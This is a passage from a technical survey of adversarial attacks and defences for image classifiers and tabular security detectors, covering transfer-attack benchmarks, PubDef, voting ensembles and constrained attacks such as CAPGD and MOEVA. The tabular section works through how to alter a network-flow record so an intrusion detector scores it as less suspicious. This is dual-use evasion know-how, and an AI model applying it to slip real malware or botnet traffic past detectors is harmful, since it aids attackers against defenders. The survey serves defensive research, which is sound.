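Wang and colleagues built their benchmark because many papers on transfer attacks make unfair comparisons. They reviewed more than a hundred attacks and tested most of them on eight undefended networks, four convolutional and four transformers, and on five defences. Each attack had ten steps unless it aimed at a chosen wrong label. Several newer attacks were weaker than older ones. Variance tuning, an early refinement of momentum, had an average success rate of 52.7%, while two later gradient attacks reached only 36.3% and 39.9%.

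They recommend comparing an attack mainly with others of the same type, because attacks of different types can be combined. They also advise researchers to save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, since a real attacker usually has to do so and saving rounds each pixel value to a whole number. They recommend using the current standard weights for the ResNet models, which are more robust than the older ones, and reporting how much computation the attack takes. The benchmark also shows that an attack that does well on undefended models may do badly on defended ones, so tests need to include several kinds of network and defence.

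The table shows success rates in per cent for examples made on a ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255. Swin is an undefended transformer. HGD, which Liao's team used to win the 2017 competition, trains a denoiser so that the classifier's output on an attacked image matches its output on the original.

| Attack | Inception v3, undefended | Swin, undefended | Adversarial training | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
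| Plain multi-step | 17.7 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| Momentum | 37.4 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| Momentum and input diversity | 57.1 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 19.9 |
| Momentum and translation invariance | 38.9 | 19.0 | 41.7 | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| PGN | 85.5 | 73.6 | 49.0 | 75.2 | 44.5 |
| DRA | 95.0 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 93.2 | 75.3 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 88.9 |

OPS computes gradients under many random transformations and perturbations of the image, and it defeats HGD almost completely. The adversarially trained network is the hardest to fool with OPS, but its error rate is high to begin with. Even the plain multi-step attack "succeeds" on 39.7% of images, more than twice as often as on an undefended Inception v3. The network probably misclassifies most of these images without an attack. If so, the older attacks add almost nothing, while OPS adds about 21 points and DRA about 31.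 DRA retrains the source model so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely. Changing the source model can therefore matter more against this defence than improving the search for the perturbation.

It remains much harder for an attacker to make the target network give a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Of the benchmark's targeted attacks, which must do this to succeed, all except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained network. OPS has a listed rate of 45.2%, which is higher than its rate on any undefended network other than the source.

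The benchmark's list of defences does not include the three released networks, and its results cover neither AFA nor NAMEA. It therefore does not resolve the disagreement between the two 2025 papers, but its protocol would be a good way to do so.

### Attackers who can query the network

All of these evaluations tested transfer attacks, and the competition did not allow queries. Tramèr and colleagues left query-based attacks to future work, but suggested that an attacker could estimate the gradient from the target's class scores and use it in the random-step attack, which needs only one gradient.

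An Inception network takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers per image. Estimating the full gradient by changing one number at a time, with two queries for each, takes more than half a million queries per image, though a rougher estimate could take fewer. A service that limits or charges for queries would make the attack harder to carry out without making the network more robust.

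With an exact gradient, the attacker would do as well as a white-box attacker using the same method, and the static source models offer little protection against such an attacker. This method does not work if the target returns only a label, but Wang and colleagues describe decision-based attacks, a separate family that searches for an adversarial example using labels alone.

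## Training against many public models, and the rival of voting ensembles

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, revive ensemble adversarial training to defend against an attacker who downloads public models and hopes that examples made on them will transfer. They rely on other safeguards against stronger attackers, who have the network's weights or can query it many times. Their method, PubDef, trains one network on examples from several static source models. Its main rival is the voting ensemble, which uses several networks trained to have different weaknesses.

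### An attacker limited to public models

The attacker in this setting can compute gradients on any public model for the task and run any known attack algorithm. The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a network, perhaps because no suitable data are public or because doing so would cost more than the attacker could earn from the attack. The attacker can submit altered inputs to the target, but cannot make the many queries that a query-based attack needs.

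Sitawarin and colleagues expect the operator to enforce some of these limits by keeping the weights secret, returning only labels, and limiting or monitoring queries. They consider the limits realistic for tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where one failed attempt exposes the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues had allowed for a stronger attacker, who may train a copy of the defended network.

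### The choice of attack as a game

An attacker with *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms can choose among *s* × *a* attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this choice as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy on the attacked images.

In the simple version, the defender trains one specialised network for each attack and then chooses which to use. Suppose each of two networks correctly classifies 95% of examples from its own source model but only 40% of those from the other. A defender who always uses the same network gets 40%, because the attacker will choose the other source. Tossing a coin between the networks raises the expected accuracy to 67.5%, whichever source the attacker picks. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its probabilities, and linear programming can find this equilibrium efficiently. For four public models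 and the PGD attack, the equilibrium accuracy was 73.0%.

In the second version, the defender trains a single network against all the attacks and may choose any weights θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(h_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{i=1}^{s \cdot a} \pi_i\, L(h_\theta(x_i^{\text{adv}}), y)\Big]$$

Here $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the example that attack i produces from x, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the attacker chooses attack i. One network trained with equal probabilities correctly classified 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% of the examples from the four sources, so the defender no longer has to guess which of the four the attacker will use. Equal probabilities are a heuristic, because nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium of this larger game.

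The probabilities add up to 1, so clean and adversarial images have equal weight in the loss, as in the half-and-half mixture of 2017. In the simplest form of PubDef, each training step uses one randomly chosen pair of source model and attack algorithm. The researchers also tried using all pairs at once, using only the one or two pairs with the highest loss, and weighting each pair by its recent loss or accuracy. On CIFAR10, accuracy under the worst attack varied little across these methods, from 86.1% to 88.9%. On ImageNet, it was 58.6% with random choice, 62.3% with all pairs together, and 63.0% with weighting by loss. The paper gives both 62.3% and 63.0% as its ImageNet result because it uses different versions of the loss in different places.

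Unlike the 2017 procedure, PubDef takes all of its adversarial examples from static source models and none from the network being trained. It also replaces the single-step attack with PGD and includes some source models that are themselves adversarially trained.

Since no attack depends on the weights being trained, the defender can compute all the examples before training. Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out this saving but did not use it. With four source models and four versions of each training image, the preparation takes as long as 16 epochs of white-box adversarial training. Each epoch of PubDef then takes a fifth as long as a white-box epoch, so a run of 50 epochs, including preparation, takes as long as 26 white-box epochs. Making only one version of each image cuts the preparation to a quarter, and lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.5 points on CIFAR10 and 0.2 on ImageNet.

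### One source model for each type of training

Training on every public model would take a lot of computation, so the defender needs a way to choose a few. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a source model's training procedure mattered more than its architecture or data augmentation. They sorted the public models into four types: ordinary models, models adversarially trained against ℓ∞-bounded perturbations, models adversarially trained against ℓ2-bounded perturbations, and models trained to withstand image corruptions.

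The defender starts with one ordinary model, chosen arbitrarily, and the most robust public model of each other type. After training, the defender attacks the network with examples from every public model. If another model of the same type produces stronger attacks than the chosen one, the defender swaps it in. There was one swap on CIFAR-100, one on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. Public ℓ2-robust models are hard to find for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so PubDef used three source models for those datasets instead of four.

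### Results against 264 transfer attacks

For each data set, the researchers collected 24 public models, half ordinary and half robust. They ran 11 attack algorithms on each model, for a total of 264 transfer attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under the most successful attack. The adversarially trained network is the highest-ranked model with PubDef's architecture on RobustBench, a public ranking of robustness to white-box attacks.

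| Defence | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, worst attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, worst attack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

About half of PubDef's 19.8-point lead on CIFAR10 comes from higher clean accuracy, and the rest comes from greater resistance to attack. The worst attack lowered PubDef's accuracy by 7.5 points and the adversarially trained network's by 16.5 points.

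The comparisons on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may overstate PubDef's advantage. The public source models for both data sets seem to include the adversarially trained baselines. Unless the researchers excluded these models when testing the baselines, the worst attack on each baseline was a white-box attack, while PubDef faced only transferred examples. The CIFAR-10 source models include none of the baselines, so the result there is the most reliable.

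PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. Under the worst of the attacks it trained on, its accuracy was 90.3% on CIFAR-10, 52.6% on CIFAR-100 and 70.6% on ImageNet. Under the worst of the remaining attacks, accuracy was 1.7, 1.8 and 7.6 points lower. The remaining attacks are not a fully held-out test, because the rule for choosing source models compares all 24 public models and changed the choice on two data sets. A defender who knows the public models may reasonably compare them all, but the results are then weaker evidence of how well the defense would resist attacks made on a model that someone publishes later.

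The most successful attack on ImageNet combined momentum with several image transformations and used a ResNet-50, the same architecture as the defended network. Plain PGD also did better than most of the elaborate algorithms. Sitawarin and colleagues then tried 33 attacks that each computed examples on four public models at once. The best of them left CIFAR10 accuracy at 91.7%, so it was weaker than the best attack from a single model.

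The 11 algorithms do not include the flat-region attacks, such as PGN and AFA, that often succeed against the networks released in 2017. The researchers also left stronger attacks made on several models, such as AdaEA, to future work. Like the 2017 figures, the scores do not account for an attacker who tries several attacks on the same image.

### How much each source model contributes

To see which source models matter, Sitawarin and colleagues removed one type at a time from the CIFAR10 training.

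| Source models used in training | Accuracy under the worst attack, % |
|---|---|
| All four types | 88.6 |
| Without the ordinary model | 83.4 |
| Without the ℓ∞-robust model | 80.6 |
| Without the ℓ2-robust model | 60.1 |
| Without the corruption-robust model | 56.9 |

The strongest attack always came from the model type left out of training. This was still true when a second model of another type replaced the missing one, so that the network still had four sources, although the loss from omitting the corruption-robust model became noticeably smaller.

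Training against one type of model sometimes protected a network against another type, but the reverse did not always hold. A network trained only on examples from an ℓ2-robust model had over 80% accuracy on attacks from the ℓ∞-robust models, while training on examples from an ℓ∞-robust model gave little robustness to attacks from the ℓ2-robust ones. Training on examples from a corruption-robust model also protected well against attacks from ordinary models.

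The choice within each type matters too. With one randomly chosen model of each type, average accuracy under the worst attack was 77.3% instead of 88.6%. With four models drawn at random from all 24, it was 62.9%, which is worse than the adversarially trained baseline. Half of the public models are ordinary, so only 7% of such draws contain all four types. Expanding a well-chosen set to 8, 12 or all 24 models raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

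Variety among the source models thus had a far larger effect here than in the 2017 ImageNet experiment, where a third static model added little. The results are compatible because the static and held-out models in 2017 differed in architecture but all had ordinary training. In the PubDef experiments, the attackers' models come from the same four types as the source models, so training on each type prepares the network for attacks that are certain to appear in the test.

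The directions of the perturbations explain part of this pattern. On CIFAR10, perturbations from different ℓ∞-robust models had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, and those from different ℓ2-robust models 0.24, so one source can represent others of its type. The similarity between the two types was 0.17. But perturbations from different ordinary models had a similarity of only 0.04, which Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge does not explain the good results against unseen ordinary models.

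### When the attacker exceeds the limits

PubDef gives no protection against an attacker who has its weights, since white-box PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to zero. Query-based attacks also did much more damage to PubDef than to the adversarially trained network. The table shows CIFAR10 accuracy under the Square attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and uses the target's class scores to decide which changes to keep. The lower half shows accuracy when the operator also adds random noise to every input, which makes the answers to queries less informative.

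| Network | Added noise | Clean, % | After 100 queries, % | After 1,000 queries, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 96.3 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | none | 85.3 | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| PubDef | none | 96.1 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| No defence | σ = 0.02 | 89.2 | 75.4 | 66.2 |
| Adversarial training | σ = 0.02 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| PubDef | σ = 0.02 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 79.8 |

With noise, PubDef does slightly better than adversarial training under attack and is almost four points more accurate on clean images. However, the noise lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by 7.2 points, so defending against queries as well removes most of its lead in clean accuracy. With half as much noise, PubDef has 92.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.6% after 1,000 queries, slightly below the adversarially trained network's 76.5%.

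Sitawarin and colleagues note that an attacker with enough money and skill might get around the defence by collecting training data, paying people to label it, and training a private source model. Their tests cover only public source models and perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget.

### Voting ensembles that separate their members' weaknesses

Voting alone gives little protection, so the defender has to train the members to differ. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, let each member learn from adversarial examples made on the others. They start with an image x and a second image $x_s$ chosen at random, and look for an altered version of $x_s$ that member i processes as if it were x:

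$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; \|f_i^{\,l}(z) - f_i^{\,l}(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i^{\,l}$ is the output of layer l in member i. If x shows a cat and $x_s$ a ship, the result still looks like a ship, but its features in member i resemble those of a cat. The other members then train on this image with the label "ship". At every step, each member supplies examples and trains on those from the others, so the sources keep changing. In ensemble adversarial training, the source models are static.

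A member can learn the right answer by relying on fragile patterns that differ from member i's, without becoming robust itself. This helps DVERGE keep its clean accuracy high. With three small ResNets on CIFAR10 and a perturbation budget of about 8/255, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. For ADP, an earlier method that makes the members disagree about the wrong classes, the figure was 60–70%. Yang and colleagues also attacked the whole ensemble with 30 altered versions of each image, and counted an image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 versions correctly. DVERGE did better than the earlier voting ensembles on this measure, but its white-box robustness remained low.

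*TRS* also introduces a training method of the same name, which uses no adversarial examples from other members. Its loss penalises the absolute cosine similarity between the members' gradients, because penalising the cosine itself would push the gradients in opposite directions and make the members contradict each other. To make the models smoother, training also searches near each image for the point where the gradients are largest and penalises their size there.

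The results support the theory that different gradients are not enough without smoothness. Under a 50-step white-box attack on CIFAR10 with ε = 0.01, an ensemble trained only to have different gradients had 0% accuracy. Also reducing the size of the gradients at the images themselves raised accuracy to 17.1%, and reducing it across the neighbourhood of each image, as TRS does, raised accuracy to 50.6%. DVERGE reached 39.1%. When ε doubled to 0.02, still below the usual 8/255, accuracy fell to 15.8% for TRS and 13.0% for DVERGE.

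### PubDef and voting ensembles compared

Sitawarin and colleagues tested both ensemble methods against the same 264 attacks. The table gives CIFAR10 accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 90.7 | 30.1 |
| DVERGE | 88.6 | 33.4 |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 |
| Frozen TRS | 86.1 | 49.9 |
| Adversarial training of one network | 85.3 | 68.8 |
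| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |

Neither ensemble was as robust as a single adversarially trained network, even when its members also had adversarial training. Adversarial examples rarely transferred between DVERGE's members, but transfer rates were not similarly low for examples made on models outside the ensemble. One likely reason is that half of the public models here were robust, whereas Yang and colleagues attacked DVERGE mainly with examples made on ordinary ensembles.

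Frozen TRS trains one network to have different gradients from a set of fixed public models, but does not train it on their adversarial examples. It scores 49.9%, far below PubDef's 88.6%. Because both defenses draw on public models, the gap seems to come from how they use them, with training directly on the examples working much better than trying to make the network differ from its sources.

The PubDef paper describes the original 2017 ensemble adversarial training in its appendix alongside the other baselines but reports no results for it, so the comparison does not show whether PubDef improves on it. A fair test would use the same source models for both methods and change only the attack algorithm and the share of examples made on the network being trained.

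### Collaborative training

Despite its name, Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training, a more recent method from *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), trains a voting ensemble rather than a single network. It computes adversarial examples on the whole ensemble and updates each member on them separately, using disagreement between members to decide which images need more attention. If two of three members disagree on an image, the image lies close to the ensemble's decision boundary and the third member decides the vote, so that member should learn the image especially well.

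When member a trains on an adversarial example x̃ made from x, the additional penalty is

$$e^{\,\mu\,|p_b(\tilde{x}) - p_c(\tilde{x})|} \cdot \|h_a(\tilde{x}) - h_a(x)\|^2$$

where $p_b$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities that the other two members give the correct class. With μ = 5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 multiply the penalty by about 33, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 multiply it by only 1.6. A similar term for clean images limits the loss of clean accuracy.

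With three small ResNets on CIFAR10, the method reached 85.7% clean accuracy, 59.3% under white-box PGD with 20 steps and 51.8% under AutoAttack. For DVERGE, apparently combined with adversarial training, Li and colleagues report 85.4%, 48.7% and 44.3%. Most of their method's advantage was present without the new collaboration terms, since the ensemble already reached 56.4% under PGD. Adding the penalties without the weights for disagreement raised this to 58.4%, and the weights added another 0.8 points. Computing the examples on the whole ensemble and updating each member separately probably contributed more than these terms did.

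These white-box results show a strength that PubDef lacks. Li and colleagues also report the best robustness to transferred examples among the ensembles they compared, but they did not test PubDef.

### Adversarially trained models as sources for attacks

The public models most useful to PubDef may also be the most useful to attackers. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on adversarially trained models. The table gives the average accuracies behind this finding, in per cent, where a lower figure means that the attack transferred better.

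| Source of the examples | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and largely for transfer between the two. The researchers suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on meaningful parts of an object, which other networks also use. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one responded to feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape should therefore affect more networks than one that changes the feathers. A few such pictures aren't enough to show that this explanation is correct.

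The size of the effect probably depends on how the source was trained. In these experiments, adversarial training used a budget of 2 levels out of 255 and the attacks used 16, so the targets faced perturbations far larger than those they had trained on. In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, by contrast, the PGD-trained source was more dangerous only to defended targets. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that ℓ∞-robust public models produced the strongest attacks, especially on CIFAR-100.

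### Transfer robustness without adversarial examples

Even the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, can change how well a network resists transferred examples. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR10 images with different settings. For the transfer attack, they computed examples on ten source models at once and looked for flat regions of high loss. The query attack was the Square attack with 500 queries. Both attacks used ε = 8/255. The table shows some of the networks' accuracies in per cent.

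| Network | Learning rate | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| One network | 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| One network | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Three voting networks, separate data | 0.1 | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| Three voting networks, separate data | 0.001 | 83 | 66 | 32 |

A lower learning rate made transfer attacks much less successful but helped query attacks. Each voting network in the table trained on a different third of the data, which made the networks differ more. At the default learning rate of 0.1, seven such networks reached 63% accuracy under the transfer attack, compared with 7% for three, although their clean accuracy was six points lower.

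Zimmer and Karame attribute the opposite effects to smoothness. They argue that a less smooth network resists transferred examples better because its gradients differ more from the attacker's, while a smoother one is harder to fool with queries. Their claim about transferred examples conflicts with the advice in *TRS* to make models smoother. Their mathematical argument is also incomplete, because making the target less smooth raises their upper limit on transfer by itself. The limit can fall only if the target's gradients also become sufficiently less like the attacker's.

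The measured effect stands even if this explanation is wrong, but it depends on the attacker. All ten source models used the default settings, and an attacker who also trained them at a low learning rate might do better. Tuning also gives less robustness than adversarial training. The best settings for one network gave 87% accuracy on clean inputs, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Based on the differences that Zimmer and Karame report, the corresponding figures for adversarial training are about 86%, 69% and 68%, though it takes much longer.

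Sitawarin and colleagues varied PubDef's learning rate only between 0.05 and 0.2 and saw no significant change. In Zimmer and Karame's experiments, a single network had no resistance to the transfer attack anywhere in that range and improved only at much lower rates. If an experiment trains a new defence and its baseline at very different learning rates, a difference in robustness could therefore come from the learning rate rather than the adversarial examples.

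## What a valid attack on tabular security data looks like

An altered row in a security table is a feasible example only if it follows the rules of its domain and could come from a real object, such as a network flow, a program or a web address. The image experiments had no such requirement, because an image whose pixels change by a few levels is still an image, so their results do not carry over directly to tabular data.

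### Rules, scales and rare classes

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on tables and describes the rules a feasible example must obey. The attacker can't control some fields, such as a person's date of birth. Every field also has a type and a range, so a packet count must be a whole number and a protocol can't be 99% TCP. Many fields depend on others. For example, a total must equal the sum of its parts.

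Scaling only partly solves the problem of applying one ε to columns in different units. Researchers usually scale each column to a common range, such as 0 to 1, but the change that ε allows then depends on the largest value in the column. If the largest flow in a data set has 100,000 bytes, ε = 0.01 lets the attacker add 1,000 bytes to any flow. Adding one flow of a million bytes to the data would raise that limit to 10,000 bytes. Categories are a bigger problem, because changing a single field can change the correct decision. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application, for example, produces a row for an applicant whom the bank may rightly reject.

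Even a numerically small change can make a row look odd. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that FGSM examples visibly leave the distribution of Adult, a data set about people's incomes, so a defender could detect them as anomalies. For this reason, *TabAttackBench* (2025) scores attacks on their success rate and also on how far a row moves, how many fields change, how well the row still fits the data, and how much the attack alters sensitive fields.

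Malicious rows may also be very rare. In CTU, a data set of university network traffic, only 0.7% of rows come from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). Out of 100,000 rows, 700 are malicious, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 993 false alarms. Losing one point of clean accuracy, which Tramèr and colleagues could accept on ImageNet, might therefore make an intrusion detector useless.

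### A network-flow record

The flow record introduced earlier has 14 packets and 1,832 bytes sent, so its mean packet size is 130.9 bytes. Suppose an intrusion detector scales these three fields from 0 to 1 and computes a linear suspicion score with weights of −10 for packets, −5 for bytes and 20 for mean packet size. To lower the score, FGSM with ε = 0.01 raises the scaled packet and byte counts by 0.01 each and lowers the scaled mean packet size by 0.01. The table compares the result with two attempts to make the row feasible.

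| Field and range used for scaling | Original | FGSM | FGSM with arithmetic repaired | One extra packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent (0–150) | 14 | 15.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Bytes sent (0–100,000) | 1,832 | 2,832 | 2,832 | 1,872 |
| Mean packet size (0–1,500) | 130.9 | 115.9 | 188.8 | 124.8 |
| Change in suspicion score | – | −0.35 | +0.66 | −0.15 |

FGSM lowers the score by 0.35, but no flow can contain 15.5 packets. The fields are also inconsistent, since 2,832 bytes in 15.5 packets would give a mean of 182.7 bytes, not 115.9. Rounding the packet count and recalculating the mean fixes both problems, but the mean then rises instead of falling. The flow looks more suspicious than before, and its mean packet size has changed by almost four times the budget.

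The last column shows a change the attacker can make, in which the malicious program sends one extra 40-byte packet, just large enough for the usual TCP/IP headers. All three fields move in the same direction as under FGSM, stay within the budget and remain consistent with one another. The score falls by 0.15, less than half as much as under FGSM. A test with plain FGSM would therefore overstate the danger to this detector, while a test that discarded all infeasible FGSM rows would find none.

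A real record has more fields, and the extra packet would change some of them too. The flow lasts 2.1 seconds, so its packet rate would rise from 6.7 to 7.1 per second.

### Changing the row and changing the object

In this example, the program sends traffic and the defender's software counts the packets and computes the mean, so the attacker never edits the row directly. Researchers distinguish between feature-space attacks, which alter the numbers the classifier receives, and problem-space attacks, which alter the traffic, file or web page itself. A feature-space attack is realistic only if the attacker can build an object that produces the altered row. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, accepts gradient-based attacks on such features under that condition.

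Building an object that produces a chosen row can be difficult because the conversion from object to row usually has no inverse. For example, adding unused data to a program changes its size and the frequency of many byte values at once. An attacker who knows which row would fool the detector may not find any working program that produces it, and the detector's gradient does not identify which edit to make.

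The attacker may not know all the fields. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* that a company may compute extra fields internally and quarantine any row that breaks a rule. They therefore treat knowledge of the rules as a separate attacker capability, alongside access to the model and its training data.

Realistic attacks also take much longer to compute. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports the average time per example. On malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a row. AIMED, which edits the program file and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works, took 45.3 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take 52 days without parallel processing.

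### Attacks that respect the rules

A constrained attack is a compromise. It works on rows, but searches only for those that satisfy a written list of rules. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy define the permitted perturbations of a row x as

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \text{ satisfies } \Omega\}$$

where Ω is the set of rules. The rules state which fields the attacker can change, the range and type of each field, and the relations between fields. To use them in a gradient attack, the researchers convert each relation into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. For a rule that two quantities must be equal, the penalty is the absolute difference between them. The FGSM row above would have a penalty of 66.9 for its mean packet size. The attack then maximises

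$$L'(x) = L(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x, \omega)$$

Their gradient attack, CAPGD, extends PGD by halving the step size when progress stalls, using momentum, and starting both from the original row and from a random point inside the budget. After each step, it also recalculates every field that the rules define in terms of others. These corrections happen during the search, unlike the one-off repair in the worked example, so later steps can respond to their effects.

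These changes make a large difference. On URL, a data set of legitimate and phishing web addresses, a neural network called TabTransformer detected 93.6% of the unaltered phishing addresses. CPGD, an older constrained attack, lowered this to only 91.9%, but CAPGD lowered it to 10.9%, so the network had seemed robust only because CPGD was weak.

CAPGD failed on the botnet data, where it did not reduce the accuracy of any of the five networks tested. The full Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) therefore adds a second stage, a genetic algorithm called MOEVA, for rows where CAPGD fails. MOEVA keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and favours those that lower the malicious score, stay close to the original and break few rules. It needs no gradient, so it also works on decision trees, but it takes much longer than CAPGD.

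### TabularBench before and after adversarial training

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy used CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks in *TabularBench* (2024). The benchmark has five data sets, three of which concern security.

| Data set | Task | Rows | Fields | Relations between fields | Share of attacked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| CTU | Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
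| Malware | Windows programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 54.5% |
| LCLD | Bad loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
| WIDS | Deaths in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 8.6% |

For URL, one rule is that the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. For CTU, the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections, and packets cannot exceed 1,500 bytes.

The five architectures handle mixed columns differently. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention to combine or select fields, RLN adjusts the regularisation of each weight, STG learns which fields to ignore, and VIME first learns to fill in missing values. The benchmark tests adversarial training, synthetic training data and combinations of the two as defences, but it does not test ensemble adversarial training.

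CAA attacks only malicious rows that the network already detects, with ε = 0.5 in the ℓ₂ norm. An altered row that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack. Robust accuracy here is therefore the share of malicious rows that the network still detects, and false alarms do not affect it. The table shows this share before and after adversarial training without synthetic data. It also shows precision on clean URL data, which is the percentage of flagged addresses that are phishing.

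| Architecture | URL, robust accuracy | URL, precision | Botnet, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 94.3 → 92.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 94.5 → 91.7 | 94.1 → 97.1 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 92.9 → 91.7 | 40.8 → 94.0 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 90.8 → 81.2 | 95.3 → 95.1 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 95.4 → 62.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 |

Before adversarial training, all five networks caught 92–95% of unaltered phishing addresses, so their clean results didn't show how differently they would respond to the attack. Adversarial training helped the first three a great deal with little loss of precision. STG and TabNet scored highest on URL, but the published accuracy and detection rates imply that their false alarms also rose, from about 9% to 22% of legitimate addresses for STG and from about 5% to 59% for TabNet. After training, TabNet catches altered phishing addresses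 largely because it flags most addresses.

TabNet failed in the opposite way on the botnet data. After adversarial training, it caught only 0.2% of botnet rows even without an attack, yet its overall accuracy was 99.3% because almost all rows are benign. Three of the other networks had little to gain because the attack barely affected them before adversarial training. Only VIME improved greatly, from 40.8% to 94.0%. The paper's remark that adversarial training improves robust accuracy in all cases is also too strong, since STG's robust accuracy on the loan data fell from 53.6% to 12.1%.

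Among networks with standard training, robustness to an attack that ignored the rules did not predict robustness to one that obeyed them. A defender who tested only with attacks that ignore the rules might therefore choose a network that is less robust to valid ones.

On the URL dataset, some networks trained with extra synthetic rows and no adversarial examples were more robust than those with adversarial training alone. No generator was best in every case. The simplest method, which mixes half the fields of one row with half of another from the same class, often worked best in combination with adversarial training.

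### Foundation models as targets and sources

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, extended these tests to TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Both are large pre-trained networks that classify a new row by comparing it with labelled rows supplied with it, so they need no training for the task. On the loan data, their robust accuracy under CAA was 8.5% and 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for an ordinary STG network. Replacing some of the supplied rows with adversarial ones raised robust accuracy on this data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%.

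These models also make transfer attacks easier. An attacker with a modest number of labelled rows can use one as a differentiable source model instead of designing and training a network. Djilani and colleagues report that the resulting examples transfer to random forests and XGBoost, both based on decision trees, and to a lesser extent to other neural networks.

### Does training on unrealistic examples help?

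Realistic examples take a long time to produce, so defenders would like to train on simpler ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether this works in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. In each domain, they trained one model on examples from a fast, unrealistic attack and another on the same number of examples from a realistic attack, then tested both against a realistic attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

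| Data | Realistic test attack | No adversarial examples | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
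| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For text, the unrealistic attack misspells words, while TextFooler replaces them with synonyms. Training on misspellings helped a little against TextFooler, but using four times as many did not help further, apparently because misspellings cover only a small part of the space that synonyms can reach.

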